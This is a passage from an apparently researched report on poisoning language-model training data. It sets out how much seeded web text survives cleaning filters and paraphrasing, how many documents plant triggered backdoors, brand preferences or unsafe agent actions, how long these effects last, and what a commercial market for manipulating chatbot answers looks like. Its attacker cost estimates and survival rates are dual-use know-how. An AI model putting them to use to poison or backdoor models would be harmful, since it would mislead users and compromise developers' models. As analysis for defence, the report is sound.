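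Researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93 per cent were empty, because advertising networks fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores pages without running them. None of the slots held a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running, and three-quarters of the slots contained a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. A few slots contained readable text, but it came from the advertising platforms' software, not from advertisers. The test excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner chooses to run.

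Graf and colleagues also tested whether a simulated attacker could improve with practice. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write comments that made a given false claim, ran each comment through the pipeline, gave the model the result and let it try again. Survival did not rise significantly over successive rounds. This weakens the idea that attackers can cheaply use published filters to test and improve their text, at least for comments, whose survival depends heavily on the host page.

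The third test covered a newer cleaning step, in which some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to paraphrase, paragraph by paragraph, between 257 and 310 documents for each of four kinds of poison. All the documents had already passed every filter.

| Kind of planted text | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
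|---|---|---|
| Garbled replies after a trigger | The trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| Replies that repeat the user's instructions after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company or product beats its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing removed about 99 per cent of the artificial strings but kept about two-thirds of the plain claims. If every page were paraphrased, an attack using artificial strings would need about 16 million random attempts to leave 250 working documents, up from 190,000 without paraphrasing. A campaign of plain claims would need about 290,000, though 250 documents may be too few to change what a model favours. Paraphrasing gives less protection if the developer also trains on the original pages.

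Rewriting seeded text hurts backdoors much more than it hurts belief manipulation, because a backdoor usually depends on an odd string staying intact, while a claim about a brand survives rewording.

### What crawlers picked up from real tools

Zhang and colleagues extracted 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit posts and comments. They kept the eight that community members had publicly described as serving generated content. They downloaded every copy that Common Crawl had archived from these addresses between January and June 2026 and checked what each page contained.

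| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Public maze run by Nepenthes' developer | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **704** | **564** |

The six monthly crawls held roughly two billion pages each, so this is about one capture in every 17 million pages. Of the five addresses that produced nothing, one blocked AI crawlers, one displayed its text only in a browser, one returned only rate-limit messages and one served ordinary blog posts. The fifth, an independent site that relayed Poison Fountain's material, doesn't appear in Common Crawl.

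The total is a minimum because it leaves out 4,353 distinct documents of generated text that Common Crawl stored from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, nearly eight times as many as all the others together. Zhang and colleagues excluded them because no post in their data had disclosed those sites. Poison Fountain's text is even harder to count because it keeps changing and other sites pass it on. Each error the team had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once in the 2,000 responses they collected, so searching for a known error can't reveal copies elsewhere.

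Still, 14 documents in six months is a small number for a service that gets press coverage and has its own Reddit community. Ten were code and four were prose. At the survival rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for the FineWeb corpus, about 0.5 of the four prose documents would survive on average.

### How the tools' output fared in four public pipelines

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the steps used to clean three web corpora (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and the training data for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They ran the tools' output through these pipelines alongside several kinds of real content. The Nepenthes pages came in two versions, one imitating books and the other web text.

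| Web text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, two versions | 5.6% and 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

| Code | StarCoder2 |
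|---|---|
| Poison Fountain code | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | 95.0% |
| Code from The Stack, a curated collection | 95.3% |

Of the real pages that passed the language check, 33.2 per cent survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8 per cent survived C4's. Poison Fountain's prose did much worse than these English pages in one pipeline and slightly better in the other. It seems to do better than the real web as a whole in both, but only 28.1 per cent of the unfiltered pages were in English. DCLM-baseline's pipeline kept almost nothing, including only 1.2 per cent of pages that FineWeb's builders had already accepted, so its low figure for Poison Fountain doesn't show that it can recognise poison.

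The result for code is clearer. Poison Fountain's code passed the pipeline almost as often as real code, and cleaning barely changed the share of hand-checked code documents that contained a defect, from 66.5 per cent to 65.2 per cent. But StarCoder2's training data comes from code repositories, so the ten code documents in Common Crawl wouldn't enter it unless someone first put the code in a public repository.

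These filters measure form, such as length and repetition, or estimate how much a page resembles good writing. None of them checks whether the page is correct. A widely used classifier that rates pages for educational value gave Poison Fountain's prose a slightly higher score than FineWeb's real pages (1.21 against 1.14). DCLM-baseline's classifier, applied on its own, passed 42.6 per cent of the poisoned prose and 11.2 per cent of real English pages.

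In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues copied the page design of the home-made tarpit, filled it with machine-generated babble and varied the format. FineWeb's pipeline kept between none and 92 per cent of the pages, depending on the format, although all were equally meaningless. Refining comments, by contrast, had failed. Attackers control the whole document on their own site, while a comment depends on a page that somebody else wrote. Testing against published filters may therefore be much more useful to someone who runs a site than to someone who comments on other people's.

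Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned examples, taken from earlier research, that can change how models behave. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points in any pipeline, and in some tests more of the poisoned version survived.

The Nepenthes page found in FineWeb fits these rates. In a simulation, FineWeb's pipeline kept 3 per cent of the archived maze pages. The crawl that contained the surviving page had captured 34 maze pages, so about one should have survived, and one did. A single page can't confirm a rate, but this is the only comparison so far between such a simulation and a released corpus.

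### Fluent text from established sites

Ordinary articles on a publisher's own site enter corpora in bulk. They are coherent, unlike the babble that tarpits produce, and unlike comments, they don't depend on a host page. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for articles from state media and found 118 million, or about 58 million without repeats across crawls. The 118 million include 8.26 million English pages from outlets that the Russian state controls. These outlets also write for human readers, so their articles aren't necessarily speculative poisoning, but a government can already use such outlets to get its version of events into training data.

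The same study gives some evidence on whether blocking by careful publishers has changed actual corpora, a question the surveys of robots.txt files did not answer. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of English state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from about 60 to 93 per cent. The number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the rise in share to publishers opting out of crawling. The effect on the whole corpus was small, because all state media made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025.

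The Pravda network, a coordinated group of pro-Russian websites, is closer to deliberate seeding. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, found the network's content in Common Crawl, along with articles from Russia's RT and from Glassbridge, an operation with links to the Chinese government. In some cases, a major open-weights model could reproduce material from these sources nearly word for word. This is better evidence that the text was in the training data than its presence in a crawl, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage it never trained on, though it could have learned the passage from a copy on another site.

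Developers can exclude propaganda sites by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes using blacklists of such sites and then dropping whole topics, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Blacklists work for well-known outlets, but they don't remove a seeded comment on an otherwise respectable page.

### What the two studies support

Public filters don't recognise poison, and automated tools could plausibly post 190,000 comments. Both points support the view that seeding favours the attacker. The low counts in Common Crawl don't refute that view, because Zhang and colleagues studied eight addresses and there is no sign that anyone has tried to place hundreds of thousands of comments to poison training data.

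Sceptics can object that the favourable odds come from a simulation that skips the spam check, the defence built to stop this kind of posting. In the field evidence, most of the captured text came from tarpits, whose output is mostly meaningless. The one tool that writes plausible errors accounted for 14 captures.

Most tarpit pages are a poor investment for activists who want to make scraping more expensive, because filters that developers already run remove the pages at no extra cost. Faulty code that passes as real code could force developers to add new checks, but only if it reaches the places where they collect code.

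Neither study could test a commercial pipeline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one, built by the AI company Reflection, in unusual detail. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages from commercial suppliers and part of Common Crawl, and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Further deduplication and filtering cut the English web portion from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, about 7 per cent of those tokens. That is not far from the 5.5 per cent of comment pages that passed Dolma 3's filters, although the first is a share of tokens and the second a share of pages.

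The methods differ more than the totals. Reflection found that the usual rules, at their usual thresholds, would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the text in its technical web data, so it designed separate rules for each subject. The rule that stopped most of Poison Fountain's prose in the public pipelines is one of those usual rules, so it may not stop as much at Reflection. Reflection's own quality classifiers might still remove the prose. Its classifier for English pages matched human judgements much better than two public ones did, but how it would score fluent text with false content is unknown.

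A developer could measure how much seeded text survives its cleaning without revealing its filters. Its staff would copy a batch of raw pages, insert harmless marked text into them, run the copy through the normal pipeline and count what remained after each step. If about 4 per cent of comment pages survived, roughly 2,500 pages would be enough to estimate that rate to within a tenth of its value. Repeating the test whenever the filters changed would show how often a single filtering decision removes all the inserted text, which a study of one fixed pipeline can't measure. The developer could also post marked comments on sites whose owners had agreed, to learn how many get past the spam checks and how many are still there when a crawler returns.

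## How many poisoned documents change a model, and whether the change lasts

In the profit formula, *n* is the number of documents an attack needs, and *q* is the chance that the effect lasts until the model is released. Both depend on how a model responds to seeded text. People who think seeding favours the attacker cite the finding that about 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes. Sceptics reply that the finding concerns simple behaviours in models that had not gone through realistic post-training.

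### A fixed share or a fixed number

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a bigger corpus doesn't protect the developer. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more pages is more likely to collect the seeded ones. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make seeding more expensive as corpora grow.

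The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model in the experiment and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Commercial training corpora are much bigger. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a study of what language models memorise, puts the corpus used to train Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens.

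The table shows how many documents of that length an attacker would need under three rules: 250 documents regardless of corpus size, a constant 0.0035 per cent of the corpus, and the 0.1 per cent used in earlier experiments.

| Training text | Fixed number | Fixed share of 0.0035% | Fixed share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | 5,400 | 155,000 |
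| 15 trillion tokens | 250 | 310,000 | 8.9 million |

By the earlier estimate, which uses the inclusion rate from Graf and colleagues, placing 250 documents through comments would cost about €9,500. In the largest corpus, placing 310,000 documents would cost about €12 million, and placing 8.9 million more than €330 million. Placing 8.9 million documents would also take nearly 7 billion attempts, about three times the number of pages Common Crawl captures in a month.

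These prices assume that a short comment counts as a document. The simulated comments averaged roughly 50 tokens, so 420,000 tokens would fill about 8,400 of them. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, even the fixed-number attack would cost about €315,000 if carried out through comments. None of the experiments tested which matters more.

### What the 250 documents did

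Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random and ran every combination three times.

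The planted behaviour was fairly harmless. The model wrote gibberish when a trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the threshold for this behaviour is between 100 and 250.

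A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The team resumed training a partly trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, on new data that contained between 0.1 and 5 per cent poisoned examples. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came with them. The amount of clean text it had trained on before the poisoned examples did not matter either.

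Two effects may be cancelling each other out in the main experiment, which increased model size and corpus size together. A larger corpus dilutes the poison, but a larger model learns more from each example. Wei and colleagues separated these effects by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times each. The larger model memorised text from fewer copies, but models of the same size memorised text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus.

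That matters because developers now train small models well beyond the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens gets almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. For a given model size, Souly and colleagues tested only from half to double the usual amount of text. Memorising a passage isn't the same as learning a backdoor, but the memorisation results are a reason to expect *n* to rise somewhat in models trained on more text per parameter.

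### Fine-tuning and further clean training

The size of the dataset also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses example answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. In the language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the dataset. Someone who seeds web pages can't easily exploit this, because developers choose their fine-tuning data more carefully than their pretraining data.

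The number of poisoned examples required also depended on the training settings. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly a model adjusts to each example, moved it from 20 to 90. The number is therefore constant only for given training settings, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

Further training on clean text weakened the effect. In the Pythia model, language switching became gradually less reliable over at least 1,700 more steps. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned documents were mixed in, but there were too few results to explain why.

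A targeted correction worked much faster. When the team fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and about 100 such examples cut it to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples corrected exactly the behaviour the team had planted. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would have to correct it by accident, which is most likely when ordinary safety training already discourages the planted behaviour.

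Souly and colleagues are cautious about what their results mean for real attacks. They did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish or assess whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training. They also did not know whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

### Planted preferences

Belief manipulation could behave differently, because a planted claim about a company competes with everything else in the training data about that company. In their training experiment, Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then compared the probability each model assigned to new sentences favouring the chosen company with the probability it assigned to the same sentences with the names swapped.

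The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the share of comparisons that the chosen company won. The results are from before fine-tuning and are averages over three pairs of companies.

| Parameters | Training text | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion tokens | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 150 million | 6 billion tokens | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 |
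| 260 million | 10 billion tokens | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 709 million | 28 billion tokens | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion tokens | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |

The effect of poisoning seems to depend more on the amount of poisoned text than on its share of the training data. If only the share mattered, the numbers in each column would be about the same, but in the 0.001 per cent column they nearly quadruple from top to bottom. The smallest model at 0.01 per cent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 per cent were both trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the shares differ tenfold. Model size also varies between these runs, so larger models may just learn more from the same text.

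More poisoned text shifts the model further, but the shift levels off at about 20 points once the model has trained on a few million poisoned tokens. At 50 tokens each, about 5,500 comments would produce a shift of roughly 10 points, and about 50,000 would produce nearly the full shift. At the comment prices given earlier, those campaigns would cost about €200,000 and €1.9 million.

There is also evidence that a model learns facts only when they make up a minimum share of its training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 30 per cent or less of the text, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them. At 40 per cent, it got about 80 per cent of the details right. Longer training barely helped at low shares. At 20 per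 cent, the model had still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 200 times.

One explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training uses it where it most improves prediction, so the model doesn't learn facts that appear below some frequency.

Those shares cover biographies of 1.28 million people, so the threshold averages between 0.00002 and 0.00003 per cent of the text per person. A seeder who repeats one claim about one company could reach that share far more easily than one who wants a model to learn a million facts. Gu and colleagues also found that the threshold falls as models get larger. The result therefore doesn't rule out belief manipulation, but it suggests that a claim which appears too rarely may have no effect.

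### What survives post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang who studied anti-AI tools) describes the earliest of these experiments to test whether the effects of pretraining poison last through post-training. The team trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers and trained them on pairs of better and worse replies, a common way to make a model more helpful and less harmful. The outcome depended on the type of attack.

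| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the private instructions in its input | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

The last attack probably failed because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters the planted behaviour. By contrast, ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model to avoid producing gibberish after a rare trigger. The poisoned models often responded strangely to harmful requests containing the trigger, but their replies were no more dangerous than those of clean models.

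The team also looked for the smallest dose of the gibberish attack that would last through post-training. The attack clearly persisted at 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. A million tokens is 2.4 times the text in the 250 documents that worked before post-training, so an attacker who needs this effect to last may have to plant somewhat more than 250 documents.

### Poisoning an agent

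Most attackers would gain little from a backdoor that makes a model write nonsense, but they could gain far more from one that makes an agent do something unsafe on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the second kind in models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn it into an agent. This post-training had three stages: example answers, pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and was rewarded for completing them.

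The study tested two kinds of trigger. One can appear in a user's own request, while the attacker has to place the other in something the agent reads. The table shows the share of prompts for which the agent took the unsafe action at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Trigger in the user's own request | Trigger that the attacker places |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
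| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes these rates look high, but Hu and colleagues point out that a widely used agent would meet a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 tries implies an average success rate of at least 8 per cent per try, and a rate of 10.5 per cent implies at least about one success in 290 tries.

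Post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. With the more successful trigger, the largest model's rate of unsafe actions was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. The unsafe action was rare before post-training because the model had not yet learned the format of conversations with an assistant. The finished models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and they took the unsafe action in at most 0.06 per cent of samples without a trigger.

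The team tested smaller doses on the 4-billion-parameter model to see how little poison would work. These tests used the trigger that the attacker has to place, and the team could afford only one training run at each dose.

| Share of training text | Documents | Prompts with at least one unsafe action in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | About 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

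The middle dose did worse than the smallest one, which the team attributes to chance. With about 1,000 test prompts, 0.8 and 1.4 per cent are only about 8 and 14 prompts. Even the results for the dose in the top row vary a lot. This run reached 20.0 per cent, but the average over three runs was 10.5.

In this experiment, 2,500 poisoned documents made a finished agent sometimes take the unsafe action when the trigger was present, and it never took that action on the same tasks without the trigger. But the backdoor was very unreliable, even with ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed, so more complicated behaviours do seem to need more text. Because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether 2,500 documents would have the same effect in a corpus 150 times larger.

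Later training can sometimes strengthen a backdoor instead of removing it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean reinforcement learning turned a nearly dormant planted behaviour into a frequent one. However, the researchers planted the behaviour during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and a weaker version did not become more frequent.

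### Preferences that fade

The planted preferences faded much more. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour and then repeated the test.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Share of the 0.1% effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 | 25% |
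| 709 million | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 | 14% |

In the largest model, using a hundred times as much poison raised the remaining shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points, so an attacker can't make up for fading by planting more text. These results came from poison laid out as a conversation, which a filter could easily recognise. When the team used plain text, which is more likely to escape notice, the two largest models kept essentially none of the preference.

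A shift of two or three points could still be worth something if millions of people ask a chatbot which brand to buy. But an attacker would struggle to detect such a small change.

### Do larger models keep poison better or worse?

In the two 2026 experiments, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that preferences lasted less well in them. The difference matters to an attacker because commercial models are far larger than any in either experiment. No published test has established why the results differ, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

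The most obvious possible explanation is the difference in aims. A trigger rarely appears in clean data, so ordinary post-training does little to remove the model's response to it. A preference between the two companies can affect any answer about them, and fine-tuning may weaken it by teaching the model to compare things even-handedly. If larger models learn to do this better, they would lose more of the preference.

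But the aim can't be the whole explanation. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in much the same way and measured them with a similar test. The preferences lasted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The fine-tuning in the later experiment may have been more thorough, since it made two passes over newer data, but nobody has compared the two fine-tuning methods directly.

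Model size could also explain part of the conflict. One experiment stopped at 1.3 billion parameters and the other started at 0.6 billion, so persistence might fall with size among very small models and then rise. In Graf and colleagues' table, the remaining shift is slightly higher at 1.3 billion parameters than at 709 million for every dose, which is weak evidence for this pattern. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the other two text formats don't show the same rise.

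The studies also differed in how much text they used to train each model. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The smallest model may have had little spare capacity for a rare association. Graf and colleagues used more text for larger models, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it kept less of the effect. Dilution therefore doesn't explain why the preferences faded.

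Finally, the tests measured different things. The agent experiment counts a tendency as a full success if it shows up in one answer out of 32, but such a tendency would barely change an average preference. Some weak preferences might look more persistent under the agent test, and some backdoors might look less persistent under a test of average preference.

Researchers could separate these explanations by planting both a backdoor and a preference in each model, then giving every model the same post-training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones last. That would answer the question at the scale that matters most, though a developer may prefer not to publish the results.

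Such a test would also cover a stage that Hu and colleagues left out. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality text. Wei and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model did not retain material that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but retained material from the last quarter better than usual. A final phase without any seeded text might therefore weaken the poison. If some seeded pages scored well enough to enter that phase, it might strengthen the poison instead.

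### General damage needs far more text

Opponents of AI who want to make a model worse at everything face a much harder task. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with varying amounts of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law:

**Damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a**

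Here *C* is a constant and *a* determines how quickly the damage falls as the share shrinks. Cutting the share to a thousandth cuts the damage to a thousandth if *a* is 1, and to a millionth if *a* is 2. The fitted value of *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. The team used larger shares of poison than backdoor researchers do, and they warn that the law may not hold for very small shares.

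In this formula the damage depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, so a larger corpus requires more poisoned text for the same effect. Other experiments suggest that even 0.1 per cent of targeted poison does little general harm, since the poisoned agents did as well as clean models on ordinary tests at that share. Wei and colleagues also found no general decline after adding up to 0.08 per cent of extra text, though most of that text was ordinary writing rather than errors.

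In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 15 billion tokens, or about 8.9 million documents of the length used in the 250-document experiment. Common Crawl captured only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in six months. Unless the material spreads much further through other sites or code repositories, it has almost no chance of making a large model worse in general. It could still affect what a model learns in a narrow area where there are few other examples.

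### What to use for *n*

No single value of *n* suits every attacker. The evidence supports roughly these values:

| Aim | Documents needed (*n*) | Does *n* grow with the corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Between 100 and 250 long documents before post-training, and up to about 600 for a lasting effect | Not in corpora of up to 260 billion tokens |
| An unsafe agent action after a trigger | 2,500 for an occasional success, and perhaps hundreds of thousands for a regular one | Unknown |
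| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | Unknown, but 0.1% of the text was not enough | Unknown |
| Favouring a company | About 5,500 comments for a 10-point shift before fine-tuning, and unknown for a lasting one | Apparently not much, in small models |
| General damage | Probably more than 0.1% of the text | Yes |
| Making developers spend more on cleaning | Enough to make them start checking | Not necessarily |

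The formula treats *n* as a threshold, which suits only the gibberish attack. When the attack aims to cause an unsafe agent action, the success rate rises with the number of documents, so an attacker would have to weigh the extra cost against the extra payoff. At about €38 for each document that gets into the training data through comments, 2,500 documents cost about €94,000 and 500,000 cost about €19 million. These figures again assume that a comment is as effective as a longer document.

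Fine-tuning is a bigger obstacle to planting a preference than the number of documents needed. An attacker could probably afford enough text to influence a model during pretraining, but in the largest models that Graf and colleagues tested, fine-tuning removed most of the effect regardless of the amount of poisoned text. In the formula, that means a low *q*, or a low payoff if a small shift survives. False facts may last better than preferences, since fine-tuning on instructions did not remove the medical misinformation that Alber, Oermann and colleagues planted.

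The pretraining experiments described here used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and those that continued through post-training used models with at most 7 billion. Both *n* and *q* are still guesses for the far larger models that would be most valuable to an attacker.

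## What a working poison earns, compared with manipulating live AI answers

Even if the poison lasts until the model is released, the attacker still has to gain something from it. In the profit formula, *V* is that gain and *d* discounts it for the delay. Sceptics doubt that either is high enough, and they can point out that the attacker could instead spend the same money on publishing pages for chatbots to retrieve when they answer questions. Those pages can affect answers within hours, and the attacker can check the result by asking the chatbot a question.

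### What each attacker would gain

| Attacker | Source of the gain | Wait with live retrieval | How the attacker finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of AI mentions | Fees from clients | Hours or days | Asks the chatbot before and after |
| Fraudster | Money from victims | Until the first victim pays | Victims respond |
| State propagandist | A government budget | Hours or days | Asks chatbots, or reads other people's tests |
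| Saboteur | Harm to AI companies | Days for an embarrassing answer, but the model itself doesn't change | Press reports, or tests of each new model |

With training, all four have to wait for a new model to come out, which can take years.

Sellers promise companies that chatbots will mention their brands. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 per cent of cases, cited a blog post where a company had ranked itself first. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reports that many buyers are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on the big platforms. Others make health products or cosmetics, which have high profit margins. Such companies need customers now, and may have stopped making the product by the time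 a newly trained model recommends it.

A fraudster takes money directly from victims. Germain found that some AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study published by its maker, and that other answers drew on self-promotional financial content. Scams tend to be short-lived because banks, hosts and police shut them down, so a fake investment site planted in training data would probably be gone before the model came out. A backdoor in an agent that handles payments could be worth much more. But if the attacker has to place the trigger in something the agent reads, they could put misleading instructions there instead, without poisoning the training data. The backdoor is worth its cost only if it works more often than such instructions do.

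State propagandists have to convince the officials who approve their budgets that the work succeeds. Outside researchers sometimes supply the evidence, since a headline about chatbots repeating Russian claims helps whoever ran the campaign make that case. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Poisoning training data suits a state better than a seller because a state can wait for results. A model that has learned a claim may repeat it without searching the web, even after the original pages have disappeared.

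Saboteurs gain the least from manipulating live AI answers, because a ridiculous answer embarrasses a company for only a few days. To make the model itself worse, they have to poison its training data, and general damage takes far more text than activists are known to have placed. A saboteur who planted a backdoor could at least test each new model by entering the trigger, but one who only wanted to lower a model's quality would struggle to distinguish their effect from the ordinary differences between models.

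### A market for AI answers

China has a well-documented market for this service, thanks largely to a consumer-rights programme that the state broadcaster CCTV airs every 15 March. For the 2026 edition, CCTV had an industry insider promote a fitness wristband that didn't exist. The insider used software that was openly on sale, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). It generated more than ten fake articles, and two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days, as Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) recounts. (TechRepublic's *China Probe* says hours.)

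Another reporter invented a smart water cup whose brand name sounds like "all fake" in Chinese. Several major chatbots recommended it within hours and added a false price, according to Zhejiang Legal Daily's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026).

CCTV also interviewed a seller identified only as Wang. In Huanqiu's text of the report, *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, Wang claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year and to be able to get a client into the top three on any platform. Wang was talking to a potential customer and had reason to boast. Wang also said that the company has to keep publishing new promotional articles because AI platforms change their algorithms every week. The need to keep publishing is more believable because it makes the service less attractive, though it also gives the seller a reason to keep charging.

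The consultancy Analysys put China's GEO market at 250 million yuan (about $35 million) in January 2026. Its *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026) forecast 3 billion yuan for 2026 and 9 billion for 2027. These figures include honest GEO as well as manipulation. The forecasts may also be optimistic, because Analysys advises companies to buy GEO services. Even 250 million yuan is about ten times what Storm's pharmacy spam might have earned in a year.

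The total also gives a rough idea of what each client pays. If Wang's company had 1 per cent of that 250-million-yuan market, a share chosen only for illustration, its 200 clients would have paid an average of 12,500 yuan each, or about $1,750. With a 5 per cent share, the average would be about $8,750. A small business could afford either amount.

### How sellers prove that it worked

Beijing Youth Daily describes how sellers show results. They ask a chatbot a question before the campaign, when the brand doesn't appear, and again afterwards. If the chatbot then mentions the brand in the expected terms, the seller counts the job as "basic delivery". Clients may also check whether the description is positive and whether the brand still appears when the question changes. Someone who sells influence over future models can't offer such proof until a new model comes out.

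Proof of this kind is still easy to fake. Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) interviewed a person who had worked undercover at a company that manipulates AI answers. The source described the work as inventing content, spreading it through many accounts and then faking delivery to deceive the client.

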